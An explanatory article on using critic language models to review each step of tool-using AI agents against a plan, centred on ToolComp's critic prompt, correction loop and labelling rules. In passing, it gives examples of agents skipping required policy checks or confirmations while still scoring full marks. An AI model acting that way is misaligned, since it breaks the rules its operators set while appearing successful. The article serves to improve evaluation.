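# Step-by-step review of tool-using AI agents by a critic model: checking tool choice and tool inputs against a plan

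## Tool-using agents and the two ways of scoring them

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a shop's order database, and using the results to decide what to do next. People use these agents to answer customers, book travel, write code and research questions, and one request can take a dozen calls or more. The common way to check whether an agent did its job properly is to look at the result. The alternative is to review each step. Because this is slow and expensive for people, developers can give the work to a second language model, called the critic. The critic reads each step alongside the agent's written plan and earlier steps, and judges whether the tool call was needed and whether its input was reasonable.

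*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes the form of critic examined here, which labels the agent's plan and then each part of every step as correct or incorrect. The data company Scale AI released the ToolComp benchmark in January 2025. Its 485 questions require an agent to chain several tool calls.

### Tool calls and the ReAct loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools and runs software that carries out the model's requests to use them. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting models to tools, defines a tool by its name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, a formal list of the parameters the tool expects. To call a tool, the model supplies the name and the arguments, and the software returns a result. A sample call from the Model Context Protocol (2026) names the tool "search" and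 passes one argument, the query "otters".

If the model calls a tool that does not exist, or passes arguments that break the schema, it gets an error message. But a call can satisfy the schema and still be useless. For example, a request for the weather in the wrong city is well formed, so the tool will return a result. Errors like this need a reviewer.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual way of recording an agent's work, in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and acting. At time $t$, the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$ of past observations and actions, and picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context, so later actions can build on it.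 On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, adding thoughts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model only from 25.7% to 27.4%. For review, the more useful effect is that every call comes with a stated reason, which a reader can compare with the call.

Yao and colleagues wrote an action and its input together, as in search[entity] or finish[answer]. Nath and colleagues separate them, so that one ReAct step consists of a thought, an action (the name of the tool), an action input (the arguments) and then an observation (what the tool returns). Suppose a teacher asks an agent what it will cost to take 28 pupils to the local maritime museum, and the agent has a web search tool and a calculator. The run might go like this:

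| Step | Thought | Action | Action input | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the ticket price for school groups. | web_search | maritime museum school group ticket price | Adults 14 euros; school groups 6.50 euros per pupil |
| 2 | There are 28 pupils at 6.50 euros each, so I should multiply. | calculator | 28 * 6.50 | 182 |
| 3 | I have the total and can answer. | finish | 182 euros | None; the run ends |

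Both numbers in the calculator's input can be traced, one to the teacher's request and the other to the search result. Finishing is also an action, with the answer as its input, so a critic can judge whether the agent stopped at the right moment.

Many models now call tools through a built-in interface instead of writing out the ReAct format. Nath and colleagues used that interface for every model they tested except OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not support it. A step still has a tool name, arguments and a result, but the thought may be missing. Even when the thought is present, it may not reflect how the model decided, as Mohammadi (2026) notes in *trajectory-judge*, a study of models that review agents.

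### The action plan

An agent in ToolComp writes an action plan before its first tool call. According to the prompt, the plan should be a bulleted list of high-level steps, each with the name of a tool and how the agent would use it. It should not include specific calls or an attempt to answer the question. For the museum trip, the plan would be to search for the school-group price, use the calculator to multiply it by the number of pupils, and return the total.

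Planning helps because the calls depend on one another. For example, the agent can't use the calculator until it knows the price. About 85% of ToolComp's questions need at least three calls and a fifth need seven or more, so an agent that considers only its next step can easily stray from the task. Yao and colleagues saw this in a sample of ReAct runs with wrong answers. They attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors, which include runs where the agent got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

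Catching a mistake in the plan also wastes the least work, because no tool has run yet. When Nath and colleagues built their benchmark, human annotators checked the plan and corrected it where necessary before the agent called any tools. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen any search results or error messages, so a sensible plan may rely on a web page that does not exist. The instructions for the next stage therefore allow the agent to deviate slightly from the plan if it thinks this is necessary.

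### Scoring the outcome and scoring the steps

A run, which the papers usually call a trajectory, is the sequence of steps from the request to the final answer. Outcome-only scoring gives the run one mark for its result and ignores the steps that led to it. Authors use "outcome" for three different things: the final answer, the final reply and the end state.

For a question with a fixed solution, scoring the final answer means comparing it with a reference. Even this takes some judgement. Nath and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make the comparison and told it to ignore bad formatting, and o1-preview got 61.83% of the questions right. When they used a program that accepted only exact matches, o1-preview scored 38.92%. They looked at the answers on which the two methods disagreed and found that formatting explained every disagreement.

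An agent that deals with customers often has no reference answer to match. A judge model can instead read the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and decide whether the agent handled the case well. Mohammadi calls this an outcome judge. Its weakness is that the agent may not have done what its reply says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that tells the user it has booked a flight. Anthropic reserves the word "outcome" for the end state of the environment, which in this example is whether the reservation exists in the database.

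*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service that uses end-state scoring. When a conversation finishes, a program compares the database with the one correct final database and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1, so a run has to pass both checks. The agent can choose its own route, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that many different runs can be correct if they lead to the target state. Each task must allow only one correct end state, so the τ-bench team ran every retail task more than 40 times to find and remove ambiguities. The team also concedes that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. For example, an agent could break the shop's policy by registering a return without asking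 the customer to confirm it, and still score 1.

Step scoring labels each step, or each part of a step, and these labels can disagree with the outcome in both directions. In the museum trip example, suppose the agent skips the search, enters a guess of 6.50 into the calculator as the price, and happens to be right. The final answer is still 182 euros and earns full marks, although the agent made up one of its two inputs. If the agent instead searches and finds the right price but then multiplies it by 26, the run fails even though the search was correct. A run can even fail without a bad step, for example if the museum has raised its prices but not updated its website.

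Real runs look like this too. Yao and colleagues read ReAct runs by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of those with correct answers. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for every step of 1,000 runs. In successful runs on HotpotQA, annotators marked 14.0% of the steps as incorrect. In failed runs on BFCL, a collection of tasks that take several rounds of tool calls, they marked 64.3% of the steps as correct. The labelling rules also count later steps that depend on a mistake as incorrect until the agent fixes it or moves on to something unrelated, so the 14.0% may include the consequences of errors as well as new ones. This rule makes the 64.3% more striking, because steps marked correct could not depend on an unfixed mistake.

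How much an outcome score can miss depends on what the judge sees. A judge that sees only the request and the final reply cannot tell apart two runs that share both, whatever happened in between. Mohammadi's example is an agent that refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check that the shop requires. Its reply is identical to that of an agent that did the check, so even a more capable judge could not distinguish them. Checking the database would not help here either, because the agent refunded the right amount.

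There is still a serious case for outcome scoring. Anthropic advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, and tests that require a set sequence of tool calls penalize those approaches. This objection applies less to a critic that judges only whether a step was reasonable than to a fixed checklist, but such a critic can still mistake an unfamiliar approach for a wrong one.

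### From mathematics to tool use

Step scoring for language models developed in mathematics, where a solution splits easily into lines and a program can check the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, on grade-school word problems. The comparison included reward models, which are trained to score the output of other models. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that depend only on whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the steps. For the step labels, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, and the researchers counted everything before it as correct and the rest as incorrect.

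Their results give little reason to supervise individual steps if only the final answer matters. Without reward models, training on final answers alone left 23.5% of answers wrong, and training on worked solutions written by people left 22.3% wrong. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% from the first method contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the second. The contrast is complicated by the outcome reward model (ORM), whose scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The researchers caution that this may be peculiar to their dataset.

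Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found that step labels had a clear advantage in final answers as well. The study used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback, with some 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Its PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts gave the right answer to 78.2% of a set of test problems from MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. This beat both picking with an ORM and taking a simple majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, changing only the type of label, and step labels again gave better results.

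Labelling on that scale takes a lot of human time. In their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human labellers. Nath and colleagues did something similar for tool use. People labelled the steps in the benchmark, while GPT-4o, acting as the critic, labelled the much larger set of runs used to train their reward models. This kind of critic is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions and gives reasons with its labels, whereas a PRM has learned from such labels to produce a score.

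Steps are harder to label in tool use than in mathematics. A line of algebra can be checked against the lines above it, but whether a tool call is correct depends on what earlier calls returned, what the user meant and the rules the agent works under. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* even says that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and must be estimated from the eventual outcome. Fan and colleagues partly address this by adding a neutral label for reasonable steps that make no progress, such as opening a valid web address and finding the page gone. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to try things, and neither "correct" nor "incorrect" is a good label for a reasonable attempt that fails. Lightman and colleagues also had a neutral label, but they used it for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid.

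An agent's mistakes can also do lasting damage. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may send a mistaken email or delete an essential file. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets developers flag a tool as read-only or destructive. By default, a tool with no flags counts as able to change things and possibly destroy them. It makes little difference whether the critic judges a web search before or after it runs, but the critic can prevent a mistaken payment only by judging it beforehand.

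## What the critic is given, what it is asked and what it returns

ToolComp's critic reviews each call after the tool has run, so it can repair a run but can't prevent a bad call. Nath and colleagues print its full prompt, so readers can check exactly what its verdicts are based on. The design is still relevant, although the critic's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)*, one of ToolComp's two leaderboards, is now in a section headed "Legacy". More recent critics do much the same job but are given different material and reply in a different form, and comparing them with ToolComp's critic helps to show which choices matter.

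### What the critic reads

For each ReAct step, the critic receives:

- the list of tools and the current date
- the user's question
- the action plan
- the history of earlier steps
- the latest step and its observation

The critic also gets a shortened copy of the agent's instructions, without the sentence that allows the agent to deviate slightly from the plan. Nath and colleagues tell the critic to assume that the plan and the earlier steps are optimal, so the agent is freer to take a detour than the critic is to approve one.

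The observation lets the critic judge with hindsight. Suppose the agent in the museum example searches for the school-group price while the museum's website is down. The query was sensible, but a critic that sees the empty result may mark the query as wrong. It may also approve a careless query that happened to find the right page. Some mistakes, however, show up only in the result. If the search returns prices for a different maritime museum, the query was probably too vague, and a critic that read only the query might not have noticed.

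Fan and colleagues' critic has far more hindsight, because it reads the complete run before it labels any step. They try to counter this by telling it to judge each step only on the information available at that point. ToolComp's critic is given no such instruction and has no neutral label, so it has to label the failed museum search correct or incorrect.

Hindsight helps when the labels are used to choose the best of several finished runs. The reward models that Nath and colleagues trained on the critic's corrections chose better when they had seen the observations. But hindsight biases labels that are meant to judge whether the agent acted sensibly, and it isn't available to a critic that has to approve a payment in advance, because there is no observation yet.

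ToolComp's critic does not receive the correct answer. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference such information makes in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. Their critic, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reviewed runs by three smaller models on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. They then trained each smaller model on the critic's feedback and measured how many tasks that model completed.

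The critic had two kinds of help, which the researchers could take away separately. One was a detailed prompt that described typical errors, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a check that the shop's policy requires. The other was information that the agent never saw, including the reference actions for the task and the criteria for success. The small models completed the following percentages of tasks after training:

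| Critic's prompt | Reference actions and criteria | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Yes | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Detailed | No | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Minimal | Yes | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Minimal | No | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |

With the detailed prompt, removing the reference information lowered the trained models' success rate by 7.5 percentage points on average. Replacing the detailed prompt with a minimal one, while keeping the reference information, lowered it by only 2.7 points. So what the critic knew about the task mattered more than how detailed its instructions were. This is indirect evidence about the critic, because Zeng and colleagues measured the success of the models it taught, not the accuracy of its labels. Reference actions also exist only for tasks that somebody has already solved, so a critic reviewing a real customer's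 request has to work without them. Such a critic can still be useful, since all three models completed more tasks after learning from even the least informed critic than they had before training, when they completed 24.5%, 42.4% and 47.8%.

### What the critic has to decide

Nath and colleagues give the critic a short test for each part of the step:

- The thought is correct if it is roughly reasonable and the action and action input fit it.
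- The action is correct if it names a reasonable function, on the assumption that the agent can't do even simple arithmetic without a tool.
- The action input is correct if it is reasonable and the action is correct.

The critic's judgement depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", which the prompt doesn't define. The human annotators who labelled the benchmark used the same word. They marked a step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, and incorrect if it was nonsensical, wrong or unreasonable.

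Some vagueness is hard to avoid here. Nath and colleagues chose overlapping tools to encourage different valid runs. An agent that needs the population of Japan could sensibly use Google, Wikipedia or Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers factual and mathematical queries. A more exact test would have to favor one of these and so penalize agents for choosing another.

The critic checks a thought partly for consistency with what the agent does next. If the agent writes that it needs the price for adults but then searches for the price for school groups, the thought fails even though the search is useful. The test for inputs depends on the action, so an input to the wrong tool can't be correct.

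Three labels with two possible values give eight combinations. The dependence between action and input rules out two of them, and in one more all three parts are correct. That leaves five ways for a step to be faulty. When Nath and colleagues sorted the steps that their annotators had corrected, they ended up with exactly these five. On the museum trip, they might look like this:

| Thought | Action | Action input | Example |
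|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Incorrect | The agent plans to multiply the price by 28 pupils but enters 26 in the calculator. |
| Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | The agent writes that it needs the total for 28 pupils, then searches the web for the total. |
| Incorrect | Correct | Correct | The agent writes that it needs the adult price but searches for the school-group price. |
| Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | The agent decides that it needs the adult price and searches for that. |
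| Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | The agent decides to check the weather and calls a weather tool. |

The prompt also has two rules about particular inputs. One requires the final answer to be a list of values in the order of the question, without sentences or units, so that a program can compare it with the reference. In the museum run, the critic would therefore have to reject "182 euros" and ask for "182". The sentence in the agent's own instructions that forbids extra text in the answer doesn't mention units.

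The other rule forbids using information that comes from neither the prompt nor a tool call. Nath and colleagues give the example of a company's ticker symbol, the short code that identifies its shares. A model should look up the symbol before using it, even if it remembers it. Each input value must be grounded, meaning that a reader can trace it to the request or to an earlier observation. The critic's instructions contain this rule, but the agent's do not. It applies most directly to the steps that the critic writes itself.

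### What the critic returns

The critic first writes its reasoning, then three labels in a fixed order, and finally a complete revised step. If the agent's step was correct, the revised step should be a copy of it. Because a language model generates text in order, the labels can draw on the reasoning before them.

Nath and colleagues ask the critic to be lenient and give the agent the benefit of the doubt. But they also give it a rule of thumb that the agent's step is incorrect if the revised step differs from it. Suppose the agent searches for "maritime museum school group ticket price" and the critic would have left out the word "ticket". A lenient critic should accept the query, but if it writes down its own version, the agent's query is incorrect under the rule of thumb.

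A careful critic can satisfy both instructions by deciding whether the step is acceptable and, if it is, copying it unchanged. The order of the reply favours this, since the labels come before the revised step. But the rule of thumb has the critic derive the label from the revision, and a model that starts from what it would have done itself will find some difference in most steps. The request for leniency also appears in the paragraph about thoughts, so a model could easily apply it only to thoughts. Leniency is probably more important for action inputs, because there are many ways to word a search or write a piece of code.

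The rule of thumb also extends the ban on outside information to the agent. If the critic's revision looks up a ticker symbol, an agent that supplied the symbol from memory has taken a different step, and that step is labeled incorrect even though the agent was never told not to rely on memory.

The critic, GPT-4o, made 14,932 corrections. Nath and colleagues trained their process reward models on each pair of steps, using the original as an example of an incorrect step and the revision as an example of a correct one. They don't report how often GPT-4o rejected an acceptable step because it preferred its own wording, and any such mistakes would have carried over into training.

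Other critics avoid this conflict by replying in a different form. Fan and colleagues ask their critic for reasons and labels but no revised step, so there is no second version to compare with the agent's. The critic gives one label to each message from the agent, but the label alone does not identify which part of the step went wrong. They also tell the critic not to penalize a tool call that comes without a thought, which suits agents that use a built-in tool interface.

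Zeng and colleagues write their critic's output as

$$(z_t, c_t, \tilde{a}_t) = C(h_t, a_t; x)$$

Here the critic $C$ reads the history $h_t$, the agent's latest action $a_t$ and the information about the task $x$. An action is everything the agent does in one turn, including any tool arguments. The critic returns a label $z_t$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), a written critique $c_t$ and a corrected action $\tilde{a}_t$. It needs to supply the critique and the correction only when the label is 0.

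*ProCeedRL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, uses a critic that gives scores from 0 to 10. In one of its prompts, the critic also returns an analysis, a suggested action and the reasoning for that action. This format seems to suit lenient review better than ToolComp's labels, because the critic can give a step a high score and still suggest an improvement.

Zeng and colleagues found that the critic's written explanation was more useful for training than the corrected action it supplied. They trained four models on two benchmarks, τ²-Bench and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each turn that the critic had marked as incorrect, they left the mistake in the context and trained one version of the model to produce the corrected action and another to produce the critique. Training on the critique worked better in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.0 percentage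 points on average.

Much of that average comes from Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on WebShop, where the difference was 17.7 points. Across the other seven combinations, the difference averaged 3.1 points but was still consistent. A plausible reason for it is that a corrected action only shows what to do in one situation, while a critique can name the rule that the agent broke. Training on both beat training on the critique alone in six of the eight cases.

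### The correction loop

Nath and colleagues needed the revised steps because they used the critic to steer the run as well as to label it. The procedure goes like this:

1. The agent writes an action plan. The critic checks it and replaces it if it is wrong.
2. The agent writes a step, and the software runs the tool call.
3. The critic reads the step and its observation, then returns three labels and a revised step.
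4. If all three labels are correct, the agent's step joins the history. Otherwise the revised step takes its place.
5. If the step that joined the history is "finish", the run ends. If not, the agent continues from the updated history with a new step.

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and could make at most 15 tool calls per run. Nath and colleagues discarded runs that never reached a final answer. They also had the agent attempt each question without correction, to compare with the corrected run.

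The agent ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the critic at 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At 0, a model picks the most likely continuation each time, so the critic should give nearly the same verdict if it sees the same step again, though that doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more accurate.

The critic was much more capable than the agent. On ToolComp's own questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 12.81% of the final answers right, and the two versions of GPT-4o that Nath and colleagues tested got between 58% and 59%. For the training data, they kept only questions on which four models, including a version of GPT-4o, had all reached the same answer, so the critic mostly reviewed work on questions it could probably solve itself. This makes its corrections more trustworthy, but they offer little evidence about how well a critic reviews work on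 questions it can't solve.

ToolComp replaces each faulty step before the agent continues, so a step labelled incorrect should contain a new mistake. Fan and colleagues also count steps as incorrect if they depend on an earlier mistake, so comparing the share of incorrect steps in the two datasets would be misleading.

The final answer of a corrected run is also partly the critic's work, so a correct answer does not show that the agent could have reached it alone. The critic can even end the run by replacing the agent's step with "finish" and an answer.

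The loop is also safe only if a wrong call does no harm, because the original call has already run by the time the critic replaces the step. The corrected call then produces its own observation. This is fine for ToolComp's eleven tools, which look up information or calculate something, but not for tools that make payments.

Human annotators did the critic's job for the benchmark. The agent was FireFunction-V1, an open-source model built for tool use. The annotators, who had access to the same tools as the agent, labelled its plan and then the thought, action and action input of every step. If they marked any part as incorrect, they had to rewrite it before the agent could continue. This produced 1,731 step labels. Nath and colleagues then reviewed all the examples with three trusted annotators. They also ran four strong models on the questions and re-examined any question where all four disagreed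 with the reference answer.

### A worked example: Japan's population in ten years

Nath and colleagues print one of these annotated runs. The task is to calculate Japan's population in ten years from its 2023 birth rate, death rate and population, assuming no migration. A human annotator assigned all the labels in this example, so they illustrate how step review works but not how well GPT-4o does it.

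The agent's plan was to calculate the growth rate with Python, then calculate the future population, and only then search for the figures that both calculations need. After that, the plan went round in circles. The annotator marked it as incorrect and wrote a shorter one that starts with a search, continues with Python and ends with "finish". The run then went as follows:

| Step | Thought | Action | Agent's action input | Annotator's replacement input |
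|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | google_search (correct) | "Japan 2023 population growth rate using birth-rate, death-rate, and population" (incorrect) | "Japan 2023 birth-rate per 1000" |
| 2 | Incorrect | google_search (correct) | "Japan 2023 death-rate per 1000" (incorrect) | "Japan 2023 population" |
| 3 | Correct | python_interpreter (correct) | Code with a population of 124,352,000 and a growth rate of +0.0012 (incorrect) | Code with a population of 124,620,000, 6.6 births and 11.7 deaths per 1,000 people |
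| 4 | Correct | finish (correct) | 118,408,275 (incorrect) | 118408275 |

The annotator accepted all four actions and rejected all four inputs. If the labels had covered only tool choice, the run would have appeared error-free.

The query in step 1 asks a search engine to do several things at once, including a calculation. The search returned an article about the fall in births. It reported that Japan had more than twice as many deaths as births in 2023, but the part that Nath and colleagues print does not give the rates. The problem with the query came partly from the annotator's plan, which proposed using the search tool "to calculate the population growth rate". The agent's first thought repeats that wording. This illustrates the risk of assuming that a corrected plan is optimal. The annotator accepted the thought but replaced the query with a simple request for the birth rate.

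That simpler query happened to return a Wikipedia extract with both rates, 6.6 births and 11.7 deaths per 1,000 people. But the agent repeated its previous thought word for word and searched for the death rate. The annotator had accepted this thought in step 1 but rejected it in step 2, because the agent now had both rates and needed only the population. The action was still correct, since finding the population also required a search.

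The query in step 2 is clear, relevant to the question and easy for a search engine to handle. It would have been the obvious next query if the earlier search had returned only the birth rate. A critic can tell that it is unnecessary only by reading the earlier observation.

In step 3, the agent was right to use Python, and its formula for compound growth was sound. The problem was the numbers. Its growth rate of +0.0012 means that the population grows by 0.12% a year, and none of the observations that Nath and colleagues print supports this. The birth and death rates from the corrected search give a different result:

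$$\frac{6.6 - 11.7}{1000} = -0.0051$$

The population therefore shrinks by 0.51% a year. The agent's code and the annotator's code lead to these projections:

$$124{,}352{,}000 \times 1.0012^{10} \approx 125.85 \text{ million}$$

$$124{,}620{,}000 \times 0.9949^{10} \approx 118.41 \text{ million}$$

After the annotator corrected the code, the agent reported the right number in step 4 but wrote it with commas, and the annotator rejected it for that reason alone. The written instructions require a plain answer that a program can match, but they don't mention commas. The only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", so the commas get the same label as the made-up growth rate in step 3, even though that mistake reverses the direction of the forecast.

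The corrected search had returned a population of 124.62 million, but the agent used 124,352,000 as the starting population in its code. That number exactly matches the 124,352 thousand given in the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Current Population Estimates as of October 1, 2023*, so it is unlikely to be a lucky guess. It doesn't appear in the search results that Nath and colleagues print, but they cut those results short, so the agent may have found it in the part they left out. The agent may also have remembered it from training, in which case the value was true but ungrounded.

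A grounded value can also be inaccurate, so after tracing a value to its source, the critic would still have to check whether the source is right. The annotator's rates of 6.6 births and 11.7 deaths per 1,000 people come from a search result, but the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Summary of Vital Statistics* gives 6.0 and 13.0 for 2023. With the official rates and the official population, the projection is about 115.9 million, 2.1% below the reference answer. This is only a rough check, because the ministry's main figures leave out foreign residents.

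Differences between sources are a good reason to allow some tolerance when grading final answers. Nath and colleagues told their answer grader, GPT-4 Turbo, to accept numbers within 10% of the reference and not to work out the answer itself. For this question, that would allow anything from about 106.6 to 130.2 million. The agent's original projection of 125.85 million is only 6.3% above the reference:

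$$\frac{125.85 - 118.41}{118.41} \approx 0.063$$

If nobody had corrected the code, the grader could have passed a run in which Japan's population grows instead of shrinking. It could also have passed an agent that made no projection and submitted the 2023 population, which is about 5% above the reference. The right answer written with commas would also have passed, because the grader ignores formatting.

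The 10% tolerance is too wide for this question because it is about twice the change that the agent had to calculate. The reference answer implies that the population falls by about 5% over the ten years. With a 3% tolerance, the projection from the official figures would have passed, and the answers with a growing or unchanged population would have failed.

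## The plan and the earlier steps as yardsticks

ToolComp's critic labels each step by comparing it with the agent's plan and the earlier steps, both of which it has already reviewed. Any mistake it missed in them can therefore affect its labels for all later steps.

### Reviewing the plan

To check the plan, the critic sees the question, the date, the list of tools and the agent's instructions for writing a plan. Nath and colleagues have it consider:

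- whether the plan is reasonable given the available tools
- whether it is clear and concise
- whether it is missing any steps

The critic explains its reasoning, labels the whole plan correct or incorrect, and writes a revised plan if the label is "incorrect". It should object only to a plan that is clearly wrong. This is easier to do for plans than for steps, because the critic doesn't have to write its own version of a plan it accepts, so it is less likely to reject a plan over wording.

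The list doesn't mention the order of the steps, and the wrong order was the main fault in the agent's plan for Japan's population. The plan included the search it needed but put it too late, so a critic would have to reject the plan as unreasonable instead of citing a missing step.

Nath and colleagues tested how well 16 models could judge plans. They showed each model a plan that an annotator had rejected and the annotator's corrected version, and asked which was better. A tie earned half a point, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 66.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview did best with 81.8%, and the two versions of GPT-4o scored 71% and 72%. In the correction loop, GPT-4o had to judge a single plan without knowing whether anything was wrong with it. The test scores suggest that some faulty plans got through, though the test didn't directly measure how well models judge a single plan.

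A critic can also review a plan repeatedly. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 poster) tests this on household tasks such as making coffee, where each plan is a sequence of small actions. The critic marks actions to remove, points out missing ones and gives its reasons, and then a second model rewrites the plan. In one example, the critic objects to picking up a potato to fill a coffee pot. The loop ends when the critic has no more objections or after five rounds.

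The critic had no objections left for 62% of plans after one round, 89% after two, 96.5% after three and 99.7% by the fifth. Hariharan and colleagues call these plans fixed, but the loop doesn't test whether they work.

They also compared the critics with human labels on 1,408 actions. Google's Gemini 2.5 did best when used as both critic and planner. It found 89% of the faults, up from 74% without the loop, and 99% of its objections were right. DeepSeek-R1, used in both roles, found 68% with or without the loop. So a plan that the critic accepts can still contain faults.

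The researchers assume that each round removes at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the remaining errors on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|E(\pi_{k+1})| \le (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\,|E(\pi_k)|$$

Here $E(\pi_k)$ is the set of errors in the plan $\pi_k$ after round $k$. This can't hold for errors that the critic never notices. The critics often missed links between distant actions, such as picking up an object and using it much later. They sometimes marked the preparation for a later action as redundant.

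### Assuming that the plan and the history are optimal

ToolComp's critic has to assume that the plan and the past actions are optimal, so each step label indicates whether the step is right if everything before it was right.

This assumption keeps the critic focused on the new step. If the agent has already wasted two searches, its third shouldn't get a worse label because of them. The assumption also suits the correction loop, where the critic has already replaced everything it found wrong. It helps with training reward models too, because the original step and its revision share the same history, so only the two steps are compared.

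If the critic misses a mistake in the plan, it could later reject a step that corrects the mistake. Suppose the plan for the museum trip says to look up the adult ticket price, and the critic accepts it. The agent then realizes that the visitors are pupils and searches for the school-group price instead. The critic could reject this search because it departs from a plan that the critic has to treat as optimal. A search for the adult price would probably pass because it fits the plan.

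Mistakes in the history carry over in a similar way. If an early search returned the price for a different maritime museum and the critic didn't flag it, the agent's calculation will use a value grounded in the history and correct arithmetic. The critic then has no basis for rejecting the calculation or the final answer, although both are wrong.

"Optimal" is also a much higher standard than the critic applied earlier. A plan passes if it isn't clearly wrong, and the critic is supposed to be lenient with steps too. A mediocre plan can therefore pass the first review and count as optimal in every later one. The history may also include steps that the critic wrote as corrections, and the instruction discourages the critic from reconsidering any that were bad.

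It is also unclear how strictly the critic should enforce the plan. The critic isn't given the sentence that lets the agent deviate slightly, but Nath and colleagues don't explicitly ask it whether a step follows the plan either. Critics might therefore range from accepting any reasonable step to rejecting every detour. Giving the critic that sentence would be an easy improvement.

### When an earlier mistake is still there

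The assumption makes less sense for a finished run that nobody has corrected. Fan and colleagues, who review such runs, use nearly the opposite convention. They count a mistake against every later step that depends on it until the agent fixes it. A false statement that the agent never relies on can be neutral.

Suppose the agent on the museum trip searches for the adult price and nobody corrects it. The two conventions would give these labels:

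| Step | History assumed optimal | Mistakes carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the adult price, which is 14 euros | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Multiply 28 by 14 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Finish with 392 euros | Correct | Incorrect |

Both sets of labels are defensible. The multiplication is sensible given the price the agent has, but it doesn't bring the teacher any closer to the right total. The first convention is better for finding the step that needs fixing, and the second is better for seeing how much of the run the mistake affected.

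Fan and colleagues adopted their rule partly to make labelling less ambiguous and partly to avoid crediting steps that build on a mistake. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. But they were not compared with annotators who worked without the rule, so it is hard to know how much it helped. The rule could raise agreement, because annotators who agree on the first mistake will often agree on the steps after it, or lower it, because a disagreement about the first mistake can spread to the rest of the run.

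The rule can also make a weak agent look better than it is. Of the five agents that Fan and colleagues studied, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, so it had less time to build on its mistakes. The share of correct steps is therefore a poor way to compare agents. Even for choosing among finished runs, whether the rule helps depends on the critic.

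### Plan quality, adherence and justified departures

A single label on a step can mix up three separate questions about the plan:

- Is the plan good? A plan to multiply the ticket price by 28 is incomplete if it doesn't include looking up the price, even if the agent looks it up anyway.
- Did the agent follow the plan? If the plan includes using the calculator but the agent multiplies without it, the agent hasn't followed the plan, even if it gets the right total.
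- Was a departure justified? If the plan is to use the museum's website but the site is down, the agent has a good reason to look for the price elsewhere.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework with separate critics for plan quality and plan adherence. Each critic gives a score from 0 to 3. The framework was developed mainly at the data company Snowflake, and "GPA" refers to goals, plans and actions.

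The plan-quality critic checks whether the plan chooses suitable tools, uses them as described and avoids looking up information the agent already has. It receives the record of the whole run, but Jia and colleagues forbid it to use later events as evidence against the initial plan. This stops it from marking down a sensible plan because a website later went down. If the agent writes a new plan partway through, the critic checks whether that plan deals with the problem that prompted it.

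The adherence critic compares the agent's actions with the plan. For full marks, the agent must complete every step or explicitly justify any departure by citing an external cause it could not have foreseen. Skipping a step counts against the agent even if it doesn't make the answer worse. In the museum trip example, an agent could still get full marks if it explained that the website was down, but not if it skipped the calculator.

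Under this standard, an agent that notices a flaw in its own plan may lose marks for rightly departing from it, because its reason isn't external. It would do better to write a new plan first, since the critic would then compare its later actions with that plan. An agent can also get full marks for following a bad plan, so the adherence score means little without the quality score.

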